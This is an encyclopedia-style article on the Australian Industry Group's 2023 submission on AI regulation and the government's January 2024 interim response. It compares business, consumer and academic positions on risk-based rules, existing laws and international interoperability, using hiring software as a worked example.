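# The Australian Industry Group's submission to the 2023 Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper

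## Ai Group and the debate on AI rules before the submission

The Australian Industry Group (Ai Group) is a national employer association. The "Ai" in its name comes from "Australian Industry", not artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 it made a submission to the federal government on how Australia should govern AI. The submission responded to "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", a discussion paper that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had issued on 1 June that year. The department asked whether existing laws and voluntary codes were enough or whether AI needed further rules.

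Ai Group traces its origins to December 1873, when employers formed the Iron Trades Employers' Association after a general strike over the eight-hour day. It took its present form in July 1998, when the Metal Trades Industry Association merged with the Australian Chamber of Manufacturers. Ai Group lobbies governments and advises firms on workplace law.

Ai Group's *2023-2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy* (2023), a submission on cyber security from April of that year, gives the usual figure for how many businesses the group speaks for, which is more than 60,000, with over a million staff. That figure includes partner organisations. The legally registered organisation had only 2,672 members on 31 December 2025, according to the Fair Work Commission's *The Australian Industry Group's annual return of information* (2026). The two figures have different dates and count different things,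 but most of the 60,000 businesses are clearly not members of the registered organisation.

In its cyber security submission, Ai Group listed its members' sectors as manufacturing, construction, engineering, transport and logistics, labour hire, mining services, defence, civil airlines and information technology. Most of these industries buy AI rather than build it. Rules on AI can apply to the developer, who makes a system, or to the deployer, who uses it. An employer that screens job applications with purchased software is a deployer, and the European Union's AI Act, still a proposal in 2023, listed recruitment as a high-risk use.

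There is little evidence of how Ai Group's members were using AI in 2023. Ai Group did not survey its members about AI until mid-2024, for *Technology Adoption in Australian Industry 2024* (2024). In *Workforce and regulatory upgrades needed to drive tech uptake in industry*, Ai Group reported that 84 per cent of 182 businesses were adopting technology, mainly to raise productivity, and that industry wanted regulatory certainty as it took up AI. The 84 per cent covers all technology, not just AI. In *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, the Australian Bureau of Statistics described business use of AI in 2021–22 as very low. So in 2023 Ai Group was probably speaking for many firms that had not yet started using AI.

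### What Ai Group had argued before 2023

Ai Group had already set out its views on AI at some length in *Australia's AI Action Plan*, a submission dated 1 December 2020. The government of the day was drafting a plan to spread AI through the economy and had sought comments in *An AI Action Plan for all Australians*. The same department, under a later name, issued the 2023 discussion paper. Much of Ai Group's 2020 submission dealt with investment, research and skills. Ai Group discussed regulation mainly as a possible obstacle.

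Ai Group wrote that Australia was behind its peers in AI investment and that regulation "could make or break the growth of an industry at its early stages". The reasoning is that investors who face heavier rules in Australia can put their money elsewhere. Ai Group did not want "free rein for rogue AI operators", but it did want the government to check any new form of regulation against best practice abroad and against how much support other countries were giving their AI industries.

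This argument applies better to developers than to most of Ai Group's members. A freight company will not move abroad over a rule on routing software, though it may delay buying the software. Ai Group also did not estimate how much investment might be lost because of AI rules. It passed on feedback from businesses about other obstacles to adopting digital technology in general. Firms did not know where to start, had no time to assess the options or struggled to make a business case.

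Ai Group also complained about the number of agencies consulting at once. It listed more than a dozen reviews and initiatives that touched on AI, including reviews of privacy law, critical infrastructure, foreign investment and consumer product safety, some with deadlines close together at the end of the year. Each agency had its own objectives, and Ai Group feared "fragmented and conflicting regulation" if nobody coordinated the agencies. Among other remedies, it proposed that agencies assessing the impact of a new rule should ask whether it would hold back investment that another part of government was trying to encourage.

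Ai Group cited the Assistance and Access Act of 2018 as an example of how not to regulate. Under the Act, security agencies can require technology companies to help them access encrypted communications. Ai Group thought Parliament had rushed the law through and hurt overseas trust in Australian products. It also objected to rules that try to eliminate a risk instead of managing it, and held that government should impose regulatory barriers only where they bring the community a clear net benefit. As a lighter alternative, it supported regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. The Australian Human Rights Commission had proposed one for testing AI's effects on human rights. Ai Group asked that firms be free to choose a closed, one-on-one version to protect their intellectual property. Other firms and the public would presumably learn less from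 a closed trial.

Ai Group emphasised technical standards as a way to keep Australia's approach to AI consistent with other countries'. Expert committees agree on these specifications through bodies such as Standards Australia and, internationally, ISO and IEC. Ai Group had contributed to Standards Australia's roadmap for AI standards, published in March 2020. It argued that standards could give firms and government an ethical and governance framework for AI without regulation. A law can also "call up" a standard, which makes following the standard part of complying with the law. Ai Group wanted the government to represent Australian industry in global forums so that AI policy, regulation and standards would be consistent between countries. It also wanted the government to keep helping to pay for Australians to take part in writing the standards.

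Ai Group then warned that "particular interests" could have undue influence on international standards, and it asked for "an Australian filter" before Australia adopted them. But each change Australia makes to a standard is a difference that importers and exporters have to deal with. Helping to write the standards early on would reduce this problem, since Australia should then have less to change later.

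Ai Group also criticised agencies for writing technical rules themselves, as it said they had done for the energy efficiency of products, arguing that they usually lacked the expertise. That may well be true, but an industry body could also be expected to prefer standards committees, because industry has a seat on them and does not have one when officials draft regulations.

Ai Group returned to the subject in 2022 with a submission to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on the *PMC automated decision making and AI regulation issues paper*. It wrote that its members were "grappling with these changes in different ways", the same phrase it had used in 2020.

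Although it is about cyber security rather than AI, Ai Group's submission of April 2023, two months before the discussion paper, has the clearest case of the group preferring an existing law to a new one. Ai Group opposed the government's idea of making cyber risk a specific obligation of company directors. It argued that section 180(1) of the Corporations Act already obliges directors to act with care and diligence, so a separate duty would expose them to liability without giving them any new reason to improve security. It accepted that cyber regulation needed updating and that too little of it left the country exposed, but it worried that legislation dates quickly and that a single approach would suit neither small firms nor large ones.

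It cited results from a diagnostic tool that nearly 1,200 businesses, mostly in manufacturing and related industries, had completed since 2018. Only a quarter of the micro-businesses reported effective cyber security, compared with more than half of the medium and large firms. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) often relied on outside providers because they had few specialists of their own. Such firms would have similar trouble meeting a duty to assess AI systems they had bought.

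### The discussion paper of June 2023

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in *Responsible AI Australia have your say* (2023) that it was consulting because of ChatGPT's impact over the previous six months, the need for public trust and the steps other countries were taking. Australia had adopted an AI ethics framework in 2019, but its principles were voluntary. The department now asked about further voluntary measures, enforceable ones or both. Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, called the task "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with" in his statement *Safe and responsible AI*. He pointed to A$41 million in the latest budget for the National AI Centre and a program to help small and medium-sized enterprises adopt AI responsibly.

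*Mind the Gap* (2023), by the law firm Cornwalls, explained that the department's discussion paper used "AI" to cover everything from neural networks to simple algorithms that follow rules set by a person, and that it also included some automated decision-making that involved no AI. By that definition, many firms were using AI that would never have said so. The paper excluded the labour market and skills, national security, intellectual property and purely military uses, according to the summary on APO, an online library of policy research. An employer association might have had a good deal to say about the labour market and skills.

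At the centre of the paper was a draft risk-based approach, meaning regulation whose duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could do. Under such a scheme a spam filter needs very little checking and a surgical robot needs a lot. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, set out the three levels:

| Level | Impacts | What the user of the system must do | Examples |
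|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training | Spam filters, chess programs, chatbots that direct customers to services |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Specific and comprehensive self-assessment, plain-language notices, further risk management | First check of a business loan applicant's creditworthiness, generative AI that assesses students or teachers, chatbots that direct people to emergency services |
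| High | Very high: "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" | Impact assessment with peer review by outside experts, published explanations, further risk management | Surgical robots, self-driving cars that make real-time decisions |

The draft's risk levels applied to uses rather than technologies, so chatbots appeared in two of them. Moving from medium to high risk added the most cost, because only the high level involved outside experts. The boundary was also hard to place. The draft treated harm that is "difficult to reverse" as medium risk and "irreversible" harm as high risk, but that distinction may not matter to a small business that fails after being wrongly refused credit. Both examples of high risk involved physical danger. A hiring tool looks closest to the medium-risk loan check, so it would probably have had the same rating in Australia, while the European Union's draft classed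 it as high risk. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) describes the European method as a list of specific uses, whereas the Australian draft relied on a general description of impacts. A list is easier for a firm to apply, but a general description is more likely to cover uses that nobody has thought of.

Many of the duties in the table are ex-ante rules, which apply before any harm occurs. For example, experts must review a surgical robot before a hospital may use it. Other laws apply mainly after harm has occurred, through penalties or compensation.

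The Australian Government noted that firms developing or using AI were already subject to privacy, online safety, corporations, intellectual property and anti-discrimination laws, as well as sector rules for medical devices, motor vehicles, airline safety and financial services. Much of this law is technology-neutral, meaning it governs conduct or outcomes whatever technology is involved. An employer who unlawfully rejects applicants because of their age breaks anti-discrimination law whether a manager or a program sorted the applications. Technology-neutral law can also be ex-ante, meaning it applies before harm occurs. Workplace safety law, for example, requires employers to deal with hazards from any machine before anyone gets hurt.

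Rules are interoperable when a firm can meet one country's requirements and another's without doing the work twice, for example by using one set of safety tests for both European and Australian regulators. The department, quoted in iTnews's *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*, called Australia "a relatively small, open economy" and said harmonised rules would affect its access to AI systems sold worldwide. For businesses that buy their AI, this is arguably a stronger argument for interoperability than the one about investment. If Australian rules are unusual enough, an overseas supplier may decide that complying with them is not worth the effort.

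The department asked 20 questions, including which risks existing regulation missed, when general solutions were better than technology-specific ones, which measures from other countries would suit Australia and whether the government should ban some high-risk uses outright. The last seven questions dealt with the risk-based approach. Several were directly relevant to the kind of firm Ai Group represents. They asked whether the approach suited some organisations better than others given their size and resources, how to fit it into existing processes such as privacy assessments without duplication, and whether it should be voluntary or mandatory, for developers, deployers or both. Another asked how the approach could apply to general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models have many uses, so a scheme that classifies AI by use has no obvious risk level for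 them.

The consultation opened on 1 June 2023 and was due to close on 26 July, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources extended it to 4 August. The department received 510 submissions, according to its *Published responses*, and made 448 of them public.

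## What the 2023 submission argued

Ai Group's submission does not appear to be readily available online, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' consultation page, *Supporting responsible AI*, now shows only a closed survey. According to secondhand accounts, Ai Group argued that duties should grow with risk and not depend on the technology, that the government should use existing laws before writing new ones, and that Australian rules should fit with those of other countries. Its detailed recommendations and evidence remain unclear, but Ai Group made similar arguments in 2020 and 2024, and other business groups took much the same positions in their 2023 submissions.

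Hiring software is a useful test of these arguments because firms in every industry hire people. A manufacturer might buy a program that has learned from past hiring decisions to rank people with career breaks lower. Women would tend to rank lower even if the program had no information about anyone's sex, because they are more likely than men to have taken time off to care for children. In its *Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2024), a submission to a parliamentary committee, Ai Group suggested that AI could instead reduce human bias in recruitment by removing references to career breaks. The effect depends on how the supplier builds and tests the program.

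### Duties that depend on risk, not technology

The same technology can do very different amounts of harm depending on how it is used. A firm might use one language model both to draft job advertisements and to reject applicants. Assessments cost money and regulators have limited staff, so it makes sense to concentrate on the uses where a mistake would be serious. The argument for technology neutrality is that an applicant unfairly denied a job is no better off if a manager made the decision instead of an AI. Rules about a particular technology also date quickly. Communications Alliance, the main telecommunications industry body, pointed out in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023) that European legislators had already had to amend their draft AI Act to cover large language models and general-purpose AI.

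Communications Alliance wanted any risk-based rules to focus on the purpose of using AI, not the activity the AI performs. It also argued that governments should not regulate something done with AI if the same thing is legal by other means. Its example was the European proposal to ban AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. Some gambling advertisements arguably do this without AI, though that could also be a reason to ban those advertisements.

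Few respondents opposed the idea of scaling duties to risk. The law firm HSF Kramer (2023), which had made its own submission under an earlier name, reviewed a sample of the published responses and found general support for it, including from Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. The consumer group CHOICE also supported it in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), but wanted an economy-wide AI law that restricted some high-risk uses and prohibited others. Support for a "risk-based approach" is therefore weak evidence of how much regulation a respondent wants.

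Risk levels are also in some tension with technology neutrality, because a scheme of risk levels for AI alone is not technology-neutral. It needs a definition of AI, and it would not cover an employer who scored applicants with a paper checklist as biased as an AI system. Communications Alliance acknowledged that general AI-specific legislation "inherently deviates" from technology neutrality. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, treated neutrality as a default that the government would depart from where a neutral law could not deal with a risk or make the most of an opportunity. This is probably the most workable version, although people will disagree about when a neutral law has failed.

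The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, objected to the risk levels in the department's draft, arguing in its *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023) that they would not match controls to the risks of each application. For example, if a loan check and a hiring program were both medium risk, both would need the same kinds of self-assessment and notice. But the lender may mostly need to worry about wrong income data, while the employer needs to know whether the program ranks women lower.

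The Gradient Institute also criticised the draft for ignoring the public safety risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Some of these risks come from what a model can do, regardless of what its developer intended it for.

Someone also has to assign each system a risk level. According to HSF Kramer, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) warned that some parties would have an incentive to underestimate the risk. For example, a supplier of hiring software could say that its program only advises the manager who makes the decision. ADM+S also warned that human oversight can hide problems with an AI system. If the manager approves whatever ranking the software produces, the oversight does little except make the decision look like a human one.

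The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI), another national business association, offered a partial answer in its *Response to the 'Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia'* (2023). It suggested that existing regulators assess risks and issue guidance in their own sectors, which would shift some of the classification from suppliers to people who know the context. ACCI named human resources, healthcare and security as areas where AI was spreading fast and could affect many people. But hiring happens in every sector, and no regulator supervises hiring software the way one supervises medical devices.

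In its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), Ai Group suggested a graded scale like Australia's fire danger ratings, instead of a single line between high risk and everything else. More levels would reduce the burden of landing just above a boundary, but they would not solve the problem of context or help with frontier models. Neither ACCI nor Communications Alliance proposed anything specific for frontier models in 2023, but OpenAI, which builds them, recommended registration and licensing for future generations.

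### Existing laws before new ones

Communications Alliance gave the fullest version of this argument. It said that existing laws had regulated AI "quite capably" so far, and that the latest AI was changing so quickly that nobody yet knew exactly what a new law should regulate. Legislating early therefore risked getting the law wrong, discouraging investment and duplicating existing duties. It concluded that the government should look for gaps in existing law and try to fill any it found with legal concepts that already worked.

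The submission listed questions for that search: whether the law divides responsibility sensibly between developers and deployers, whether it prevents unlawful uses of AI or at least limits the damage, and whether people affected by an AI decision can find out about it, understand it and challenge it.

ACCI did not support new AI laws "at this stage" and preferred to start with voluntary measures. It backed voluntary technical standards and a regulatory sandbox, was open to a voluntary register of AI systems, and thought certification premature. It did not rule out "guardrails" where the risks and consultation with industry justified them. As evidence that existing law was adequate, it reported that its members had raised no specific concerns about it, apart from areas the government was reviewing or had recently reviewed, such as privacy and discrimination law. This suggests that businesses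 found the law workable, but it doesn't show that the law protected the people affected by their decisions, since those people are not ACCI's members.

The Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies including Google and Microsoft, made a similar argument. InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act* reported the council's view that technology-neutral laws, industry rules and standards had "worked well for decades". The council accepted that AI needed some new guardrails, but not a single AI Act. One of its examples of the current system working was manufacturing, which rather favours its case because an inspector can see that a machine has no guard on its blade but has to test a ranking to find bias.

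Several existing laws applied to the manufacturer's hiring program in 2023:

| Law | What it requires | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Federal and state anti-discrimination laws | Employers must not reject people because of characteristics such as sex, age, race or disability. A neutral-looking criterion can also be unlawful if it disadvantages one group and is not reasonable | Mostly after a rejected applicant complains |
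| Fair Work Act 2009 | Employers must not refuse to hire someone for a discriminatory reason, and in a dispute must prove that they had a different reason | After the refusal |
| Privacy Act 1988 | Employers must tell applicants that they are collecting personal information, and why. Most businesses with turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt | When the employer collects the information |
| Australian Consumer Law | Suppliers must not mislead employers about what their software does | When the supplier makes the claim, though any compensation comes later |

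So the program could well be unlawful even though nobody meant to discriminate. Ai Group was right to tell the parliamentary committee in 2024 that using AI does not excuse an employer from anti-discrimination law. It also relied on unfair dismissal law as a protection for workers, but that law does not help job applicants because it covers only employees.

These anti-discrimination laws are hard to enforce. A rejected applicant may not know that a program ranked her, and almost certainly doesn't know how it ranked everyone else. The discrimination shows up only when someone compares many applications, and only the employer or the supplier can do that. If nobody complains, the laws may have no effect on the program.

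An ex-ante duty would require someone to make the comparison before the employer used the program. For example, the supplier could run old applications through it and check whether equally qualified men and women received similar rankings. If career breaks were lowering women's rankings, the supplier could fix the program before it rejected anyone. The employer might also have to tell applicants about the program, and the test records would give applicants evidence if they complained later. HSF Kramer reported that ADM+S and the University of Melbourne's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics both stressed the importance of finding risks during design and development.

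Such a duty would be expensive for a small manufacturer, which may have too few past applicants for a meaningful test and no access to the model. The supplier could test once for all its customers. Employers also may not know what they are using. Davis and colleagues noted that many AI services were embedded in other companies' software, and that their institute's research had found few senior executives who fully knew how much their organisations relied on AI. An employer can hardly assess a system it doesn't know it has, which is a good reason to put much of the duty on developers. Communications Alliance was right to ask how responsibility should be divided.

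Consumer groups doubted that existing law was strong enough to be relied on first. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023) described Australia's consumer and privacy laws as "very weak" compared with those in the EU, the US and Asia. CHOICE thought that relying on each sector's laws would leave protection piecemeal and let businesses design their practices to avoid those laws. It wanted an AI Commissioner with the power to seek civil and criminal penalties, and a duty in consumer law to make products safe before they reach the market. That duty might not cover hiring software, since the employer, rather than the applicant, is the customer.

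One reply is that the government can strengthen weak laws without writing an AI Act. Several critics also wanted this. CPRC called for a technology-neutral consumer protection framework. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a group of law and technology researchers, proposed reforms to consumer, discrimination, administrative and privacy law. CHOICE supported a proposal from the government's privacy review to make businesses disclose what information they use in automated decisions with significant effects, and how they make those decisions. This change to an existing law could help the rejected applicant.

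"Existing laws first" can therefore mean either relying on the laws as they were in 2023 or reforming them before considering an AI Act. Relying on the 2023 laws is hard to defend in the hiring case because so much depends on applicants complaining about something they can't see. Reforming them first is much more plausible, but it takes time, and businesses that favour existing law in general may still oppose making it stricter. According to HSF Kramer, National Australia Bank wanted to rely on existing laws and add specific AI rules only where a material gap remained.

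Both sides said that Australian law was generally technology-neutral and already applied to AI, and both asked for a gap analysis. But Davis and colleagues thought some gaps were already clear and that government and industry had relied too much on voluntary ethics principles. They wanted the government to revisit the reforms recommended by earlier official reviews, appoint an AI Commissioner as an independent adviser, develop an assurance framework for businesses and pass an Australian AI Act. Communications Alliance considered general AI legislation premature.

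A new central source of expertise had wide support. Communications Alliance proposed an independent "AI capacity unit" because it doubted that existing regulators had enough technical and legal specialists. The Tech Council suggested a panel of experts to help regulators interpret current law, and the Gradient Institute wanted a government body that could also write rules for frontier models. These proposals are in effect a concession that existing laws are not enough if regulators lack the expertise to apply them to AI.

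### Rules that fit with other countries'

The Australian Industry Group argued that unusual Australian rules could lead overseas suppliers to charge more or stay out of the market, and that Australian exporters face the same problem when they sell abroad. It concluded that Australia should use international definitions and standards where it can and depart from them only with good reason.

Several bodies began with definitions. Communications Alliance objected that the discussion paper drew its definitions from a mix of international and Australian sources, and proposed a common vocabulary based on the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. ACCI also preferred OECD definitions to the one the department had taken from the International Organisation for Standardization (ISO). In its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, auDA, which manages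 the .au internet domain, recommended terms that like-minded jurisdictions already used. Definitions determine which products a rule covers. If Australia counted a simple scoring program as AI and other countries did not, its supplier might have to carry out an assessment that only Australia required.

However, interoperability does not determine how strict Australia should be, because other countries disagree. Communications Alliance favoured the voluntary approaches of the United Kingdom and Singapore and saw merit in Australia not taking a leading role in regulation. CHOICE pointed to the binding laws the EU and Canada were proposing. Each could say that its preferred approach would align Australia with other countries.

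For exporters, the argument can favour stricter rules. Davis and colleagues agreed that multinational companies save money by using one set of compliance measures and that some avoid markets with special requirements. But they added that Australian firms selling AI products in the EU would have to comply with some EU laws anyway, and that new trade agreements would probably require comparable protection. They wanted Australians to be as well protected as Europeans, but without Australia copying the text and structure of the EU's draft. A weaker Australian law would save these exporters little, though it could save money for a firm that sells only in Australia.

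Ai Group put more weight on the costs. In 2024 it told the parliamentary committee that burdening AI with costs "not imposed in competing economies" would make Australian jobs less secure. This concern goes beyond interoperability, because a firm can easily comply with two countries' rules and still pay more than a competitor in a third country that has none. If Australia tried to match whichever competitor had the fewest rules, its rules could diverge from the EU's.

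Technical standards are a more promising answer to the disagreement between countries. Two countries can have laws of different strictness and still accept the same test methods and records as evidence, so a supplier does the work once. Davis and colleagues said international standards were increasingly becoming de facto regulation and saw a strong incentive to keep them consistent with Australian law. Ai Group had also supported international standards in 2020, with its proviso about an "Australian filter".

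The hiring program shows both the value of shared standards and the need for some local checking. Under the EU's draft, a supplier with European customers would probably have to test its program. If Australia accepted those tests, the supplier could reuse them there at little extra cost. But a test on European applicants could miss a bias against Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants, because the data would include few or none of them. Australia could accept the European method and documents and ask only for a further test on Australian data. The supplier would have some extra work, but much less than under a separate Australian system.

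## How the government's interim response of January 2024 treated these points

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the government had also heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables. Its main proposal was to consider mandatory guardrails, which would be binding duties on the developers and deployers of high-risk AI.

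In its interim response, the Australian Government summarised respondents' views alongside its own conclusions and commitments, so it is easy to mistake a respondent's view for policy. The table separates the two on the points Ai Group reportedly raised.

| Point | What respondents said | What the government concluded | What the government committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Duties should grow with risk, but views differed on how to assess it | Low-risk AI should continue "largely unimpeded"; high-risk AI may need mandatory duties | Use a risk-based framework and define "high risk" |
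| Technology neutrality | Some wanted neutral or outcome-focused rules | AI may need a response of its own | Nothing specific |
| Existing laws | Industry groups preferred to strengthen them; consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones | Existing laws do not adequately prevent harm before it occurs | Consult on guardrails, and consider further changes to existing laws |
| Interoperability | Some wanted Australia to adopt and promote international standards | Australia has an interest in rules that work with other countries' | Work with other governments and consider ways to involve more Australian experts in standards |

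### Risk

Respondents who favoured the risk-based approach said it could give businesses certainty and keep costs down for those without high-risk AI. The government recorded more objections than benefits. Some respondents doubted that anyone could reliably predict or measure the risks, and some thought firms would underestimate them when assessing themselves. Another objection was that no suitable law or regulator existed to run such a scheme.

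The government adopted a risk-based approach despite the objections, making it the first of five principles. It mostly answered the objections by saying that the risk categories and the duties attached to them needed further work. Its second principle was to avoid unnecessary or disproportionate burdens on businesses, the community and regulators.

The 2023 draft had three levels of risk, but the interim response dealt mainly with high-risk and low-risk settings. Its examples of low-risk AI included monitoring biodiversity and automating internal business processes. The government probably didn't mean to include choosing which job applicants to interview, though that is arguably an internal business process. Elsewhere it gave the example of job applicants who could not understand or question the decisions of an opaque AI system.

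The law firm King & Wood Mallesons (KWM) also expected the guardrails to cover hiring. Its *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024) listed AI that predicts a person's suitability for a job among the uses the government had suggested it would treat as high-risk. Hiring software would probably have been medium risk under the 2023 draft. If KWM was right, employers in every industry could face mandatory duties when they used hiring software.

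The government did not settle on a definition of "high risk", so a firm buying software in early 2024 could not be sure whether it would face new duties. The government compared the 2023 draft and the European list with a Canadian proposal to define the term by regulation, guided by principles that included how severely a system could harm someone's safety or rights.

The government also limited the proposed guardrails to "legitimate" high-risk settings. It seems to have used the word to distinguish uses such as surgery and hiring from scams and deepfake abuse, where the user intends harm and is unlikely to follow testing rules.

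The government said it would consider specific obligations for general-purpose and frontier models, and its first principle covered risks from developing AI as well as from using it. This partly answers the objection that risk levels based on how AI is used do not suit such models.

### Technology neutrality

Some respondents wanted technology-neutral rules because rigid ones might stop working as intended when AI changed. The government reported this view but did not make neutrality one of its principles. Its five principles covered risk, burdens, collaboration and transparency, being a trusted international partner, and putting the community first. The government concluded that AI's speed and scale made harms worse and sometimes irreversible, "such that an AI-specific response may be needed".

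KWM nevertheless described the government's approach as "risk-based, technology-neutral". That could be accurate if it meant that the rules would not single out one kind of AI, such as chatbots. But guardrails that applied only to AI, like the 2023 risk levels, would not be neutral in the fuller sense that Communications Alliance wanted.

### Existing laws

Respondents identified at least ten areas of law that might need updating or clarifying. For example, it was unclear whether someone who used AI to make a deepfake could be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct. Industry groups wanted to deal with such problems through guidance from regulators or amendments to the law.

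The government reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. This understates the disagreement, since ACCI had wanted to start with voluntary measures.

The government found that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it occurred, and that the response to harm afterwards also needed more work. Some business groups had thought current law was adequate. The example of hiring supports the government's finding, because anti-discrimination law depends so heavily on complaints.

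The government did not rule out relying on existing laws after reforming them. It said that guardrails could come through amendments or a new law, and that it would build on existing requirements where a high-risk setting already had mandatory guardrails. It had also agreed in principle to change privacy law so that private organisations would have to assess the privacy risks of their riskier activities in advance, as government bodies already had to do.

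The government also listed reforms on online safety, misinformation, self-driving vehicles, copyright, and competition and consumer law. It did not list anti-discrimination law, which matters most in the hiring case.

The government was considering guardrails on testing, transparency and accountability. Developers might have to let independent experts test a system before and after release, and might have to publish its limitations and information about its training data. Organisations might have to tell people when they were using AI and make someone responsible for its safety. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic also mentioned possible forms of certification, which ACCI had considered premature.

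The government's wording varied, so it is unclear how firmly it committed itself to mandatory safeguards. It said in one place that its immediate focus was on "what mandatory safety safeguards are appropriate", which implies that there would be some, but in another it wrote "whether" instead of "what". Its list of actions supports the weaker reading, as it promised only to consult on "the case for and the form of" guardrails. A ministerial briefing released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) also described it as a commitment to "consider" safeguards. KWM's statement that the government "will seek to regulate AI" was therefore a little too strong.

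The government's finding about existing laws varied as well. In its opening remarks, it said they "likely" did not prevent harm adequately, but it later dropped "likely". The department also told a Senate inquiry that existing laws were not sufficient, according to the summary in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*.

### Interoperability

The government accepted that Australia had an interest in making its rules "interoperable with global processes". But its principle on being a trusted international partner was mainly about safety. In it, the government promised to act consistently with the Bletchley Declaration, an AI safety agreement that Australia, 27 other countries and the EU had signed in November 2023. The principle did not mention the compliance costs that concerned business groups.

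Other countries had not all moved in the same direction since June 2023:

- EU negotiators had agreed on an AI Act with quality checks on high-risk systems before and after deployment, and separate rules for general-purpose models.
- A US executive order required developers of powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government.
- Canada was introducing a voluntary code for advanced generative AI while its parliament considered legislation.

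The Australian government promised to work with its partners on interoperability but didn't say whose rules it would follow when they differed. HSF Kramer saw the benefit of coherence but pointed out that Australia's objectives might differ from those of other major AI jurisdictions, for example in the balance between developers and users. Australian firms mostly buy AI, so they may gain more than firms elsewhere from rules that make developers test their systems and share the results.

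The commitment on technical standards came closest to what Ai Group had requested in 2020. The government said it would consider ways to "bolster" the involvement of Australian experts, but it did not mention the funding Ai Group wanted.

### Immediate steps

While it considered guardrails, the government started three smaller projects. The first was a voluntary AI Safety Standard. Businesses had said there were too many AI principles and frameworks, and that they needed practical steps. The National AI Centre would work with industry to combine the existing material into one guide.

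This was probably useful for Ai Group's members. In a 2024 Ai Group survey, 63 per cent of employers said that not understanding the opportunities of AI in their business was holding them back, and 53 per cent cited skills gaps. A practical guide could help with both, at least a little. Ai Group also reported that some small businesses were waiting for the technology to advance and become clearer before investing.

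The government would also work with industry on voluntary labels and watermarks, which are signals embedded in content to show that AI generated it. KWM noted that watermarking and detection were imperfect, especially for text, and that a voluntary scheme seemed unlikely to cover all products.

The third project was a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails. Many respondents had wanted a permanent advisory body, which the government said it might consider later. HSF Kramer noted that the group's remit did not expressly include updating existing laws, even though industry groups preferred that option.

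The government reported that respondents had also called for regulatory sandboxes, which Ai Group had supported in 2020 and ACCI in 2023, but it did not commit to creating one. It announced no new funding. The A$75.7 million it cited for AI was already in the 2023–24 Budget and included A$17 million for centres to help SMEs adopt AI.

### Reactions

Technology businesses mostly welcomed the response. Kate Pounder, chief executive of the Tech Council, said clarity about regulation would help businesses plan and invest, according to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*. In Cyber Daily's *Industry responds to government's AI consultation interim response* (2024), Josh Griggs of the Australian Computer Society also welcomed it and asked for consistent, coordinated regulation. The Australian Academy of Science praised the aim of avoiding unnecessary burdens, including on research,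 in *Australian Government's interim AI response a sensible first step*.

The Human Technology Institute, which had asked for an AI Act, welcomed the government's recognition that existing laws were inadequate (HTI, 2024). The Tech Council had opposed a single AI Act, but both organisations could support the response because the government had not yet decided how to fill the gaps in those laws.

David Coleman, the opposition's communications spokesman, criticised the response for its lack of decisions and a timetable, calling it "a vanilla booklet which just kicks the can down the road". The criticism was fair, since the government set no date for deciding on guardrails.

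Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at Charles Sturt University, told Cyber Daily that the government was relying on industry's good faith. She wanted mandatory watermarking of fake material and more attention to long-term threats, such as job displacement. The consultation had not covered the labour market, so its absence from the response is not surprising. Mandatory guardrails might have resolved her complaint about good faith, but only if the government introduced them.

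Ai Group does not appear to have published a reaction to the interim response in January 2024. Its closest statement was its June 2024 submission to the parliamentary inquiry into workplaces, though the submission did not mention the interim response. Ai Group wrote that the workplace relations system needed no change "nor the imposition of any guardrails", except to give employers more flexibility.

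Ai Group called AI "not as unique as many assume" and compared it with email and the internet, which it said had not required changes to the workplace relations framework. The government concluded that AI's speed and scale might require a specific response. For hiring, the government's view is more convincing, because AI, unlike email, can rank every applicant by a criterion that nobody has examined.

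Ai Group was more favourable to outside checks on software when employers bore the risk of an error. In the same submission, it asked for an AI payroll tool that the government would create or accredit, with a guarantee that employers who used it would comply with the law. It also wanted legal protection for employers who relied on such software in good faith. A job applicant could make a similar argument for checking hiring software before an employer uses it.

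In its October 2024 response to the government's detailed proposals, Ai Group commended the government's "proactive approach" to the risks of AI but warned about the burden on SMEs.

### Whether Ai Group influenced the response

There is no good evidence that Ai Group's submission changed the interim response. The main text names several respondents, including UNICEF, Insurtech Australia and the research centre ADM+S, but not Ai Group. A footnote may cite the submission, but a citation would be weak evidence of influence. *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response* (Campbell, 2024) reports that the government drew on the ADM+S submission for a diagram of the harms that can occur at each stage of an AI system's development and use, but even this doesn't show that ADM+S changed the government's policy.

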